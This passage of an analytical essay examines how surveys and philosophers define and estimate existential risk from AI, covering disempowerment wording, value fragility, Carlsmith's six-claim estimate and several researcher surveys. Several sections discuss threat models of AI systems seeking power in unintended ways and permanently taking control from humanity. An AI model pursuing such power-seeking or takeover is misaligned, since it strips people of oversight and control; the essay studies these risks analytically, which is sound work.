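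On the general question, the median rose from 5 to 10 per cent and the mean from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions, which 1,489 people answered, the mean was 18.2 per cent. Of these respondents, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

A small change of opinion can double the median because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 49 per cent of respondents say 10 per cent or more and most of the others say 5 per cent or less, the median is likely to be 5 per cent. If another 2 per cent of respondents move up to 10 per cent, the median rises to 10 per cent. The rise of about two points in the mean gives a better idea of how far opinion moved. The answers also predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026, so the figures, though newly published, don't measure what researchers think now.

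The wording has loosened as others have repeated the results. Portfolio warns its readers that the figures aren't probabilities of extinction alone. The Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, describes the outcome as extinction or a permanent serious weakening of humanity. This omits the word "similarly" from the survey question, and a weakening could be much milder than a loss of power comparable to extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to AI Impacts' question. It calls the result "existential risk", a term that philosophers usually define by lost potential. Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing their training data, including published polls of experts, so their answers aren't independent support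 for the researchers' figure.

### What "similarly severe" means

Disempowerment is a loss of control, and an estimate that counts only loss of control does not depend directly on value fragility. The word "similarly" complicates this, because a loss of power can resemble extinction in two ways.

A similarly severe disempowerment could mean that people lose about as much power as they would through extinction, which is almost all of it. On this reading, what the AI systems do with the world doesn't affect the answer. It could also mean a disempowerment about as bad as extinction. A respondent then has to judge what life, or the whole future, would be worth under AI rule, and value fragility can directly affect the answer.

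The two readings give different answers if AI systems permanently hold all the power but act on the right values and people flourish. Someone who measures the loss of power should count this as a catastrophe, but someone who measures how bad the outcome is should not.

We can add this case to the worked example by moving 10 percentage points from "people rule well" to benevolent AI rule. The probabilities of extinction (5 per cent), AI rule with alien values (5 per cent) and AI rule with near-miss values (10 per cent) stay the same. A respondent who counts every permanent loss of power answers 30 per cent, however fragile value is. One who counts only outcomes about as bad as extinction answers 20 per cent in the fragile case, where the near-miss future is worth 0.01, and 10 per cent in the robust case, where it is worth 0.6. In the middle case, where it is worth 0.3, the answer depends on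 how close to extinction an outcome must be to count as "similarly" bad.

All three answers come from the same beliefs about who survives and who rules. Someone who sees only the 10 per cent can't tell whether the respondent thinks AI takeover is unlikely, or fairly likely but not so bad.

Some respondents interpret disempowerment in terms of value. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks, surveyed attendees in February 2026 and asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14 to 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent. Nine people gave 70 per cent or more.

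The comments show that some of these 59 people were estimating different things. One respondent wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if reflected human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today were gone. Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived, so deliberately handing power to a successor species that shared many human values didn't count. A third put the probability of extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Someone else wondered how much control most people have over their lives even now.

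The test is hard to apply to the second respondent's reading. If AI systems with near-miss values ruled, most human values would survive in some form, so this respondent might not count the outcome as disempowerment. But if value is fragile, the outcome could still be worth almost nothing. Whether fragility changes their estimate depends on whether they mean that the AI systems' values should resemble ours, or that the world those systems build should be good by our standards. If value isn't fragile, a world built by systems with similar values would usually meet both conditions.

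The summit's question also doesn't mention AI, so the 25 per cent is a median for all causes, even though people may quote it as an estimate of AI risk. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The figure doesn't represent AI researchers in general, or everyone who works on AI safety. Critics pointed out that the organisers had chosen a group with broadly similar views, and the organisers accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk.

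Survey writers could avoid most of the ambiguity by asking only about control. They might ask for the probability that, by 2100, AI systems make the main decisions about the world's future and people have no realistic way to regain control, and specify that this outcome counts whether or not people are happy with the results. Respondents would still disagree about what counts as a main decision, but believing in value fragility would no longer give them a reason to change their answers.

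### How much the wording changes the answers

We can use the three versions of AI Impacts' question to check whether respondents as a group were consistent. One version covers only extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI systems, and another covers only the next 100 years. The general version includes both cases, so neither narrower version should get a higher probability than it does.

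The version with a time limit fits this, since its mean was 1.8 points lower than the general version's, although the difference could be partly chance with samples of this size. The version about control doesn't fit, because its mean was 3.2 points higher than the general version's. Based on the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report, that difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference in 2022 was in the same direction.

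Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Some respondents may instead have read the question as conditional, and estimated how likely extinction or disempowerment would be if people could not control AI systems. Either way, respondents gave the narrower question a higher estimate, so a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys with different wording is weak evidence that their respondents disagree.

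The medians exaggerate the effect, for the same reason as in the 2024 results. The share of respondents who gave 10 per cent or more ranged from about 41 to 51 per cent across the three versions. It exceeded 50 per cent only in the version about control, which was enough to make that version's median twice as high as the others.

Other changes in wording have shifted estimates by much more than the differences between these three versions. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of every occupation being automated only by 2116. Questions that count deaths are also sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues describe a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the question was asked. The estimates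 were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other unlikely events.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised AI Impacts for framing the question around extinction, on the grounds that this framing promotes the idea. The reversal between the narrow and general versions gives the complaint some support, since it shows that wording can raise the answers. But about half of the 2023 respondents answered questions on everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, and its direct question about extinction or disempowerment came near the end.

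The comparison between "extremely bad" and "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is more relevant to fragility. Grace and colleagues note that the 2023 medians were close and suggest that most of the probability on "extremely bad" may come from extinction or disempowerment. But the mean was 9 per cent for "extremely bad" and 16.2 per cent for the general question about extinction or disempowerment. If all respondents considered extinction or such disempowerment extremely bad, the mean for "extremely bad" should be at least as high as the other mean. It should arguably be higher, because the five-option question that included "extremely bad" was conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing.

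Respondents may have put less on the worst option simply because they had to divide 100 per cent between five options. Some may also think that permanent disempowerment wouldn't be extremely bad. In the comments on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, one reader suggested that the survey's answers would be consistent if some people thought severe disempowerment was good. The reader then realised they had misread which questions were being compared, and pointed to the 100-year limit instead. The reader's first suggestion still fits the gap between the means, but we can't tell from the published averages how much of the gap it explains.

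Whether researchers appear to have become much less worried also depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14 to 9 per cent, while the mean for the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose slightly, from 15.7 to 16.2 per cent.

None of these surveys randomly assigned some respondents a question about extinction and others a question about loss of value. All three versions of AI Impacts' question contain the full phrase about extinction and disempowerment, and they differ only in the cause and the time limit. The broad agreement between their results therefore doesn't show how researchers would answer about extinction alone, or about AI rule over survivors. The question with five options can't isolate the effect of value either, because nearly everyone received it and it differs from the others in too many ways.

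A survey could test this by asking each respondent for the probability of one of three outcomes, chosen at random, with the same cause and deadline: extinction, permanent loss of control whether or not people survive, or loss of more than half of the future's value. Every respondent would then rate the value of a future ruled by AI systems with nearly human values. If fragility works as predicted, people who rate that future poorly should give a higher probability for the loss of value than people who rate it well. The rating should make no difference to answers about the other two outcomes, unless it is also related to what people expect AI systems to do.

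## Estimates that count a drastic loss of humanity's potential

Philosophers usually define an existential catastrophe by how much of the future's value it destroys. To apply such a definition, you have to decide what a surviving world would be worth, so value fragility can affect the estimate directly.

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

The most widely used definitions come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (2002) defines a risk as existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) replaces the second condition with the destruction of that life's "potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" matters because AI systems with near-miss values could fill the galaxy with activity and still produce almost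 nothing worth having.

The loss also has to be permanent. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, as an endurable disaster because humanity could eventually recover. A decade of rule by AI systems with values close to ours but not quite right would also count as endurable if people then regained power.

One of Bostrom's categories of existential risk is "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but achieves only a small fraction of the value it could have. Permanent rule by near-miss AI systems over comfortable survivors belongs in this category if value is fragile, but not if the result would be worth 60 per cent of a best feasible future.

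Bostrom's wording, read literally, also makes value fragility relevant to some outcomes in which AI kills everyone. If the AI systems survived, they would count as intelligent life from Earth, so whether this was an existential catastrophe would depend on what they did next.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, compares this definition with Bostrom's and points out that it could be taken to mean complete destruction, which Ord didn't intend. He left the threshold vague, but wrote that after such a catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains".

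By Ord's definition, an existential catastrophe can happen without anyone suffering or even noticing. He compared humanity to a child whose parents decide not to educate it. The child may be perfectly happy at the time, but has lost most of what its life could have been. He also described "desired dystopias", which people choose because they misjudge what matters. In one, they deliberately replace themselves with machines that can't feel anything. This is close to Yudkowsky's example of a mind that makes discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, except that here people make the mistake themselves. Near-miss values can therefore cause an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, whether AI systems or people hold them, if very little of value remains.

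### Lost potential and lost expected value

Ord deliberately didn't specify what "potential" means, but one meaning he considered is the value of the best future still open to us. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, saw a problem with this meaning, which is that AI systems that had taken over could still build a wonderful future if they wanted to, just as he could jump out of a window. Neither will happen, but both are open in some sense. If potential is the value of the best open future, a takeover by AI systems with near-miss values destroys none of it, so fragility can't affect the estimate.

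Greaves rejects this reading for a similar reason. She imagines a global dictatorship that has only about a 1 per cent chance of falling before humans die out. The best future still possible is as good as before, yet most people would call the takeover an existential catastrophe. She thinks a definition should also consider how likely the good futures are, which leads to a definition based on expected value.

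Suppose people living under near-miss AI rule have a 1 per cent chance of regaining control and building a world worth 0.9. If value is fragile and the AI systems would otherwise build a world worth 0.01, the expected value of the future is about 0.02. The expected value was about 0.47 in the fragile case of the five-outcome example, before anyone knew the outcome, so the takeover has destroyed 96 per cent of it. If value is robust and the AI systems would otherwise build a world worth 0.6, the expected value falls from 0.75 to about 0.6, a loss of a fifth.

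Ord also considered defining potential as the value we could expect if we followed the best possible policy. Greaves objects that many of the catastrophes people worry about are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to follow that policy. Under this definition, whether an AI takeover destroys our potential depends on who "we" are. Ord wanted "humanity" to include any new moral agents we create. If that includes the AI systems that took over, their best policy would be to build an excellent future, so the takeover has destroyed no potential. If "we" means only the powerless human survivors, even their best policy would achieve little, so the takeover has destroyed nearly all of our potential, provided that value is fragile.

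Measuring the loss against expected value also causes a problem for very pessimistic people. Someone might be 95 per cent sure that AI systems with near-miss values will take over and build a world worth 0.1, and think the alternative is worth 0.9. They would then expect the future to be worth only 0.14. A takeover would reduce this to 0.1, a loss of less than a third, so it wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe if the threshold were a loss of half. Greaves accepts that an event can't count if people already consider it nearly certain. But it would be odd if the person most worried about AI had to report almost no existential risk from it. Comparing the outcome with a best feasible future gives the answer this person probably has in mind.

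Expected value can also fall just from bad news. Carlsmith's example is learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought. Strong evidence that value is fragile would likewise lower our expectations without changing the future itself. Greaves deals with this by asking what an event would cause, not what it would be evidence of. In another of her examples, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent. The catastrophe is the takeover, not its discovery, because discovering it doesn't make the regime any harder to remove.

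Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, using the probabilities that the available evidence supports. She also considers it reasonable to judge by what actually happens. On that approach, people living just after a takeover could say only that it was probably an existential catastrophe, because the regime might turn out to be short-lived.

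With a threshold of half, the four approaches treat permanent AI rule with near-miss values over human survivors as follows, taking the resulting world to be worth 0.01 if value is fragile and 0.6 if it is robust:

| What the event must greatly reduce | If value is fragile | If value is robust |
|---|---|---|
| The value that the future actually turns out to have | Counts | Doesn't count |
| The value of the best future still open | Doesn't count while AI rulers or human rebels could still choose a good one | Doesn't count |
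| The value expected if humanity follows its best policy | Counts only if "humanity" excludes the AI systems | Doesn't count |
| The expected value of the future | Counts, unless people already thought it nearly certain | Doesn't count |

### The last step in Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's report shows where a value judgment enters an estimate. Writing while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he asked how likely AI systems seeking power in unintended ways were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the question into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

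| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
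| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's implied estimate for permanent disempowerment is 5.4 per cent, the product of the first five probabilities. Including the last probability gives 5.1 per cent, which he rounded to 5. Only the last claim is about the value of the future. Carlsmith defined an existential catastrophe loosely, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could "realistically" take. That word presumably excludes a wonderful future that the AI systems could build but never would.

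Someone who gave the last claim 50 per cent but agreed with everything else would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 2.7 per cent and the risk of disempowerment still at 5.4 per cent. If each person quoted only a headline estimate, they would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI systems are, even though they agree about everything the systems will do.

A person could reach 50 per cent in the following way. Let q be the share of disempowerments that would be catastrophic however fragile value is, because everyone dies or the AI systems want something completely alien. In the rest, AI systems with near-miss values rule over survivors. Let p be the probability that value is fragile enough to make such a future a drastic loss. The probability of the last claim is then

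q + (1 − q) × p.

If q is 0.5, someone certain that value is robust gives the last claim a probability of 50 per cent. Someone 90 per cent sure that value is fragile gives it 95 per cent, which is also Carlsmith's estimate. These values of q and p are invented, and Carlsmith wrote that he hadn't thought about this claim very much.

Carlsmith also discussed why someone might be more hopeful. The AI systems might turn out to be conscious and happy, or get what they want in a way that has value. They might be partly aligned with human values, or end up with the same goals as us if intelligent minds tend to agree once they understand enough. Carlsmith doubted that the rightness of certain goals would lead AI systems to adopt them, since a program built to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win as it got smarter. He found it harder to assess whether the benefits of cooperation might lead them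 to share our goals.

Value fragility is mainly a reason to doubt that partial alignment would be enough. For anyone who thinks a good future needs more than happiness, it is also a reason to doubt that happy AI systems would be enough. It doesn't affect the hope that AI systems will converge on our values, because systems that came to share our values exactly would not have near-miss values.

Carlsmith already gave the last claim 95 per cent, so even complete certainty that value is fragile would only raise his estimate from 5.1 to 5.4 per cent. A convincing argument that value is robust could lower it much more, perhaps by half.

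In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith said his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. If he still relied on the same six claims, the last one can't explain the rise, so he must have become more worried about the earlier steps or about routes to catastrophe that the six claims don't cover.

Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. His total ranged from about 0.1 to 40 per cent when he used low and high values for each claim, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Halving the last probability would change the estimate less than either of these ranges. He also said that his overall probability of permanent disempowerment seemed less ambiguous than some of the individual claims.

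An appendix to the report shortens the argument to three claims, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to about 4.6 per cent. The third claim, that AI systems will disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe", combines the last three steps of the longer version. A reader who disagrees only about the worth of a future under AI rule therefore has no separate probability to change.

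### Asking researchers about a drastic loss of value

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought 5 per cent was much too low. In the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that being about 95 per cent sure of avoiding such a disaster seemed "an awful lot of confidence". He suspected that multiplying a long series of probabilities had lowered the estimate. In 2017 he had also guessed that at least 80 per cent of the AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss of value from unsolved technical safety problems above 10 per cent. Carlsmith replied that this guess didn't fit what he had heard from researchers outside Bensinger's institute, and another commenter offered to bet against it.

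Bensinger ran a survey in May 2021 to find out. He sent it to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons:

| Reason for the loss | Median | Mean |
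|---|---|---|
| Humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | About 30% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended | 30% | About 40% |

Of the 19 respondents who fitted his 2017 guess most closely, 11 (58 per cent) gave an answer above 10 per cent to the question about research. He had predicted that 80 per cent would.

The five respondents who said they worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a mean answer of 80 per cent to the question about AI systems, compared with about 28 per cent for respondents from the other named organisations. With so few replies, the overall mean depends a good deal on who chose to answer. Bensinger thought that knowing his views might have influenced some people.

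"Drastically less than it could have been" also needs a comparison. For the question about research, Bensinger told respondents to imagine a similar world that had made an enormous effort on AI safety, with ten thousand coordinated researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years, rather than one that had been handed a perfect program. This somewhat reduces the direct effect of fragility. If those researchers would also get the values slightly wrong and produce an equally poor future, then our future is no worse than it could have been in his sense. He gave no equivalent instructions for the question about AI systems, and one respondent asked which worlds to compare.

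Several comments show respondents deciding for themselves how good a future had to be to avoid counting as a drastic loss. One, who answered 20 per cent to both questions, couldn't tell whether to count a future that was far better than the present but could have been drastically better still. They chose a figure in between, and said their answer would have been higher if such futures counted and lower if they didn't. Someone who thinks near-miss values would produce that kind of future could have given either answer, depending on how they read the question.

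Another respondent gave 15 per cent to the question about research and 50 per cent to the one about AI systems. They included futures in which AI systems gradually shape human preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfy them, leaving a world that people would have disliked if their thinking had developed slightly differently. This is a concern about value fragility, applied to people whose values have drifted. The respondent wasn't sure whether the question was meant to cover such futures.

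### How much has to be lost

Bensinger hadn't said how large a loss had to be to count as drastic, and commenters on the published results had very different figures in mind. One reader asked whether a future 99.9 per cent as good as it could have been would qualify. Bensinger said that losing 0.1 per cent would be very bad but not quite existential, while losing 10 per cent of the galaxies we could reach would clearly be an existential catastrophe. Other readers thought most people would require a far larger loss. One took a drastic loss to mean that the future's expected value fell to a tenth or less of what it could have been. Another quoted Ord's remark that "very little remains", and suggested calling smaller permanent losses "trajectory changes".

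Not all of these commenters were respondents, so we can't tell from the thread which threshold each respondent used. But if people who follow this subject closely can read the same phrase as anything from a 10 per cent loss to a 90 per cent loss, the respondents probably differed too. Bensinger said he would have expected the respondents' definitions to be closer to Ord's than to his own.

He had left the phrase vague because many people who worry about AI expect a failure to destroy more than 98 per cent of the future's value. The threshold could be 10, 50 or 90 per cent without making a difference to them, but it matters a great deal to someone who thinks near-miss values would produce a future worth 30 or 60 per cent of its potential value.

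In the five-outcome example, if any loss of more than 10 per cent counts as a catastrophe, the estimate is 50 per cent in the fragile, middle and robust cases alike. Even in the robust case, AI systems with near-miss values lose 40 per cent of the best feasible value and people with flawed values lose 20 per cent. With Bensinger's threshold, then, someone can report a high probability of catastrophe without believing that value is fragile, as long as they think slightly wrong values would lose more than a tenth of the best feasible value.

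The question would probably be easiest to answer consistently if it stated a numerical threshold. Bensinger said he would probably include one if he ran the survey again. A reader suggested testing several thresholds, from 1 to 99 per cent, although seeing one might influence a respondent's answers to the others. Nearly identical answers at every threshold would confirm Bensinger's view that researchers expect failures to be almost total, while any differences would show how much probability people put on futures of middling value.

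### Counting humanity's own mistakes

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). They used Bostrom's 2013 definition and attributed a catastrophe to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. They explicitly included cases in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

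If value is fragile, a definition that counts a drastic loss of humanity's potential includes losses from flawed human rule, even if every AI system did exactly what the people in charge asked.

The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 per cent and the mean was 23 per cent. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the median was 5 per cent and the mean was 12 per cent. These estimates were much lower than the ones Bensinger collected for AI systems that don't do what people intended, even though the definition covers misuse and poor governance, which should have made them higher.

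Different samples may explain part of the gap. Of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey, 1 worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared with 5 of 27 in Bensinger's. The 2020 survey also used a different format, a list with fourteen options below 10 per cent and two above 90 per cent, which may have made low answers seem more normal. One of the organisers also thought that some people might have read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction", despite the explanation, and that the phrase might sound less likely than a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been.

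The definition may have been too broad in another way. Suppose nobody ever builds very advanced AI, and a nuclear war that such AI could have prevented destroys civilisation. Humanity could have avoided this outcome by developing AI differently, so the definition includes it. The organisers meant to include such cases but admitted they should have said so, and one respondent remembered being unsure about them.

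Clarke and colleagues mainly wanted to know what kind of catastrophe researchers expected. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and give probabilities for five scenarios. Three of these involved misaligned AI systems gaining control or influence, and the median respondent gave them a combined probability of 50 per cent. The other two were deliberate misuse and war between humans. The median for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. Respondents' confidence was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

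Both surveys asked about a drastic loss of value, but Bensinger's second question covered only AI systems that don't do what people intended, while researchers answering the earlier survey put much of their probability on other causes. Neither survey asked respondents how valuable a future under near-miss values would be, so we can't tell how much of their estimates came from the belief that value is fragile.

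### Whether to count lost potential at all

People who care most about the long-term future have good reason to use these definitions, because they want to know how likely humanity is to lose most of what it could have achieved. Deaths are only one way for that to happen. Greaves mentions a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level forever, and a permanent dictatorship under which most people have miserable lives. A forecast that counted only extinction would count neither as a catastrophe. An estimate of lost control would include a takeover by AI systems, but not a bad future that people chose for themselves.

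A definition based on value can also be useful to people who disagree about how bad extinction would be. Greaves points out that an early end to humanity is not enormously bad on some ethical views, including some focused mostly on preventing suffering. People who hold these views might still regard a miserable permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe on the largest scale.

The lack of an agreed threshold is the easiest problem to fix, since anyone asking the question can state one. Greaves thinks some arbitrariness is appropriate because the concept is vague. Any threshold will still separate some very similar futures. That matters a lot if many possible futures fall between the best and the worthless, but little if nearly all are close to one or the other, as Bostrom's approach more or less assumes.

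Disagreement about values is harder to deal with, because people who expect the same future can still give different estimates. You could avoid this by asking about a list of bad outcomes described neutrally, such as a permanent global dictatorship. Greaves thinks this can help people concentrate on the most important cases, but whoever wrote the list would have to decide which outcomes were bad enough to include. People who disagreed with those choices would still mean something different by "catastrophe".

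This may not be much of a problem for someone choosing which risks to work on, who presumably wants an estimate that reflects their own values. It becomes a problem when someone averages the estimates of 44 people, because the average combines their expectations about AI with their opinions about what makes a future good, and readers can't separate the two.

Readers may not realise that the estimate involves value. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argued that writers more often use "existential risk" to mean human extinction. It quoted the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which at the time defined the term as a threat to the existence of our species. Convergence Analysis recommends that writers say "extinction" when they mean extinction. This would help, but readers could still assume that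 a 10 per cent "existential risk" is a 10 per cent chance that everyone will die.

Forecasts of lost potential are also hard to score, though people will be able to check parts of Carlsmith's. He chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. By then it should be clear whether people have built the systems he described, and whether those systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage. If humans have lost power, that may also be clear, but not whether the loss is permanent.

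Carlsmith said his claims weren't precise enough for a prediction market, and he gave numbers mainly because "significant risk" would have been even less informative. Separating the claims at least keeps the untestable part small. If humans are still firmly in charge in 2070, that will be evidence about his 5.4 per cent estimate for disempowerment, but not about the 95 per cent in his last step.

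## Estimates that measure the fraction of value lost

A drastic-loss estimate classifies every future as either a catastrophe or not, so someone has to choose a threshold. Measuring the fraction of value lost avoids that choice but requires putting a number on how good each future would be.

### What the numbers mean

Moorhouse and MacAskill define a future's value by comparing it with gambles between a best feasible future and near-term extinction. If you would prefer a coin flip between those two to the certainty of a given future, that future is worth less than 0.5 to you.

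This scale only works for people who can consistently compare any two gambles. On some moral views, certain outcomes can't be compared, and someone with such a view may have no score to report. Using the scale doesn't commit you to consequentialism, though, since you can rank outcomes by value and still think it is sometimes wrong to bring about the best one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill test the scale on a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live more or less as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and there is very little suffering among animals or digital beings. Anyone who scores this future below 0.6 should prefer a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. Most people would probably refuse the gamble, which suggests they don't find value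 very fragile.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that low scores are counterintuitive but think the intuition is mistaken, because a society can have serious flaws that its members never notice. For example, neither of two policies toward digital beings is safe on every reasonable moral view. A society might let people own digital beings that enjoy their work but could have had far better lives. Or it might give digital beings full voting rights and they might soon outnumber everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values are what matters.

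The scores also depend on how bad you think extinction is. Someone who considers it very bad because it would kill everyone now alive will refuse most of these gambles, and so give high scores even to mediocre futures. Two people can therefore agree on how far a future falls short of the best and still report different fractions of value lost.

### Value as a product of factors

In the toy model mentioned with the worked example, a future's value is the product of independent factors, so a future can do well on most factors and still lose nearly all its value. Each factor averages 1/2, and the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so with N factors the mean value is (1/2)^N.

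With five factors, the mean value is about 0.03, the median is about 0.009, and the 75th percentile is 0.034. A few very good futures pull the mean up, so a future can be better than almost three quarters of the others and still be only about average. One low factor is enough to make a future's value low. In Forethought's example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021.

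We can also work out how the futures are spread. The chance that the product is below x is

x × Σ (−ln x)^k / k!, with k running from 0 to N − 1.

For five factors, the 99.99th percentile, which is how Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future, comes to about 0.64. Measured against that, the futures divide as follows:

| Value compared with a best feasible future | Share of futures | Share of expected value |
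|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 85.6% | 36% |
| 10% to 50% | 13.8% | 56% |
| More than 50% | 0.6% | 8% |

Under this model, the probability of catastrophe is 99.4 per cent if any loss of more than half the value counts as one. The expected fraction lost is similar, at about 95 per cent. But under that yes-or-no definition, a future worth 0.4 of the best counts the same as a worthless one, even though futures in the middle row supply more than half of the expected value.

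The estimate depends heavily on the factors being independent. If all five always had the same score, perhaps because a society wise enough to get one thing right would get the others right too, the mean would rise to about 0.17, and 13 per cent of futures would be worth more than half of the best. The real factors are presumably partly correlated.

Critics point out that the number of factors matters even more. With 66 factors the mean is close to 10⁻²⁰. The model gives no basis for choosing between 5 factors and 66, so it can explain how value could be fragile but can't be used to estimate how fragile it is. Critics also object that no factor can be negative, so the model leaves out futures worse than extinction.

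### Which ethical views make value fragile

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that very few futures, say under 1 per cent, would be worth more than 0.5 unless people set out to find and promote whatever is best. They call the opposite view "easygoing". Fussiness is a little broader than value fragility, because a view can be fussy about the quantity of good things as well as their kind.

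Views on which value is proportional to resources are fussy about both how many resources a civilisation uses and how well it uses them. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that never left the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. On these views, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and a best feasible future contains as many copies of it as possible. If most other arrangements produce far less, an optimiser with slightly wrong values that filled all 20 billion galaxies with one of them would still lose almost all the possible value.

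Whether a limit on how good things can get makes value more robust depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the curve is almost a straight line, so in practice this view is as fussy as the previous one.

The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. Suppose that x star systems' worth of good things has the value f(x) = 1 − 2^(−x). This particular formula is only an illustration. One star system of common-sense utopia is then worth 0.5, and ten are worth 0.999. What happens next depends on how the view treats bad things:

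- If it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the formula, ten systems of good and one of bad are worth f(9), or 0.998.
- If it applies the formula to each separately and then subtracts, they are worth f(10) − f(1), or about 0.5. Five systems of good with nothing bad would be worth 0.97.

Only the first version is easygoing. On the second, a civilisation that filled all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach could score below 0.5 because one part in 10²² of it was bad.

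These differences matter for an AI takeover that people survive. Suppose AI systems leave the solar system to people, who build a common-sense utopia there. The AI systems use everything else for something pointless but painless. If value is proportional to resources, this future is worth almost nothing. On either version of the limited view, it could be worth 0.5 or more. The second version would give it a much lower score only if the AI systems' projects involved suffering.

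Moorhouse and MacAskill find the easygoing version implausible. On this view, if a million galaxies of good exactly cancelled a million galaxies of bad, the total would be worth 0, but adding a single star system of common-sense utopia would raise it past 0.5. That is a serious objection, but many people will still give the view some weight because it fits the common intuition that a wonderful world is worth keeping.

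The weight given to the unlimited view affects the combined score. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unlimited view and 0.8 on each of two limited views. Averaging the three equally gives about 0.53, but this assumes that the gap between extinction and a best feasible future matters equally on all three. If the gap matters more on the unlimited view, as they think it probably does, the combined score is lower.

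### Whether people would aim for the best futures

Even if very few futures are good, people might still reach one by aiming for it, just as engineers build aeroplanes even though almost no way of shaping metal produces one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people would aim for a near-best future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most powerful people will come to hold the right moral view and want to act on it. If there are moral facts, they may seem so strange that people avoid learning them, or learn them and don't care. If there are no moral facts, people will reflect from different starting points and have no reason to reach exactly the same view. They might still disagree about the best kind of pleasure, as Carlsmith's classical utilitarians do.

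Critics have replied that people who want to do whatever is best, but aren't sure what that is, should share evidence and end up with similar beliefs. But few people seem to have that motive. Most want particular things, including power and good lives for those close to them. Wealth doesn't reliably change this. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn each year.

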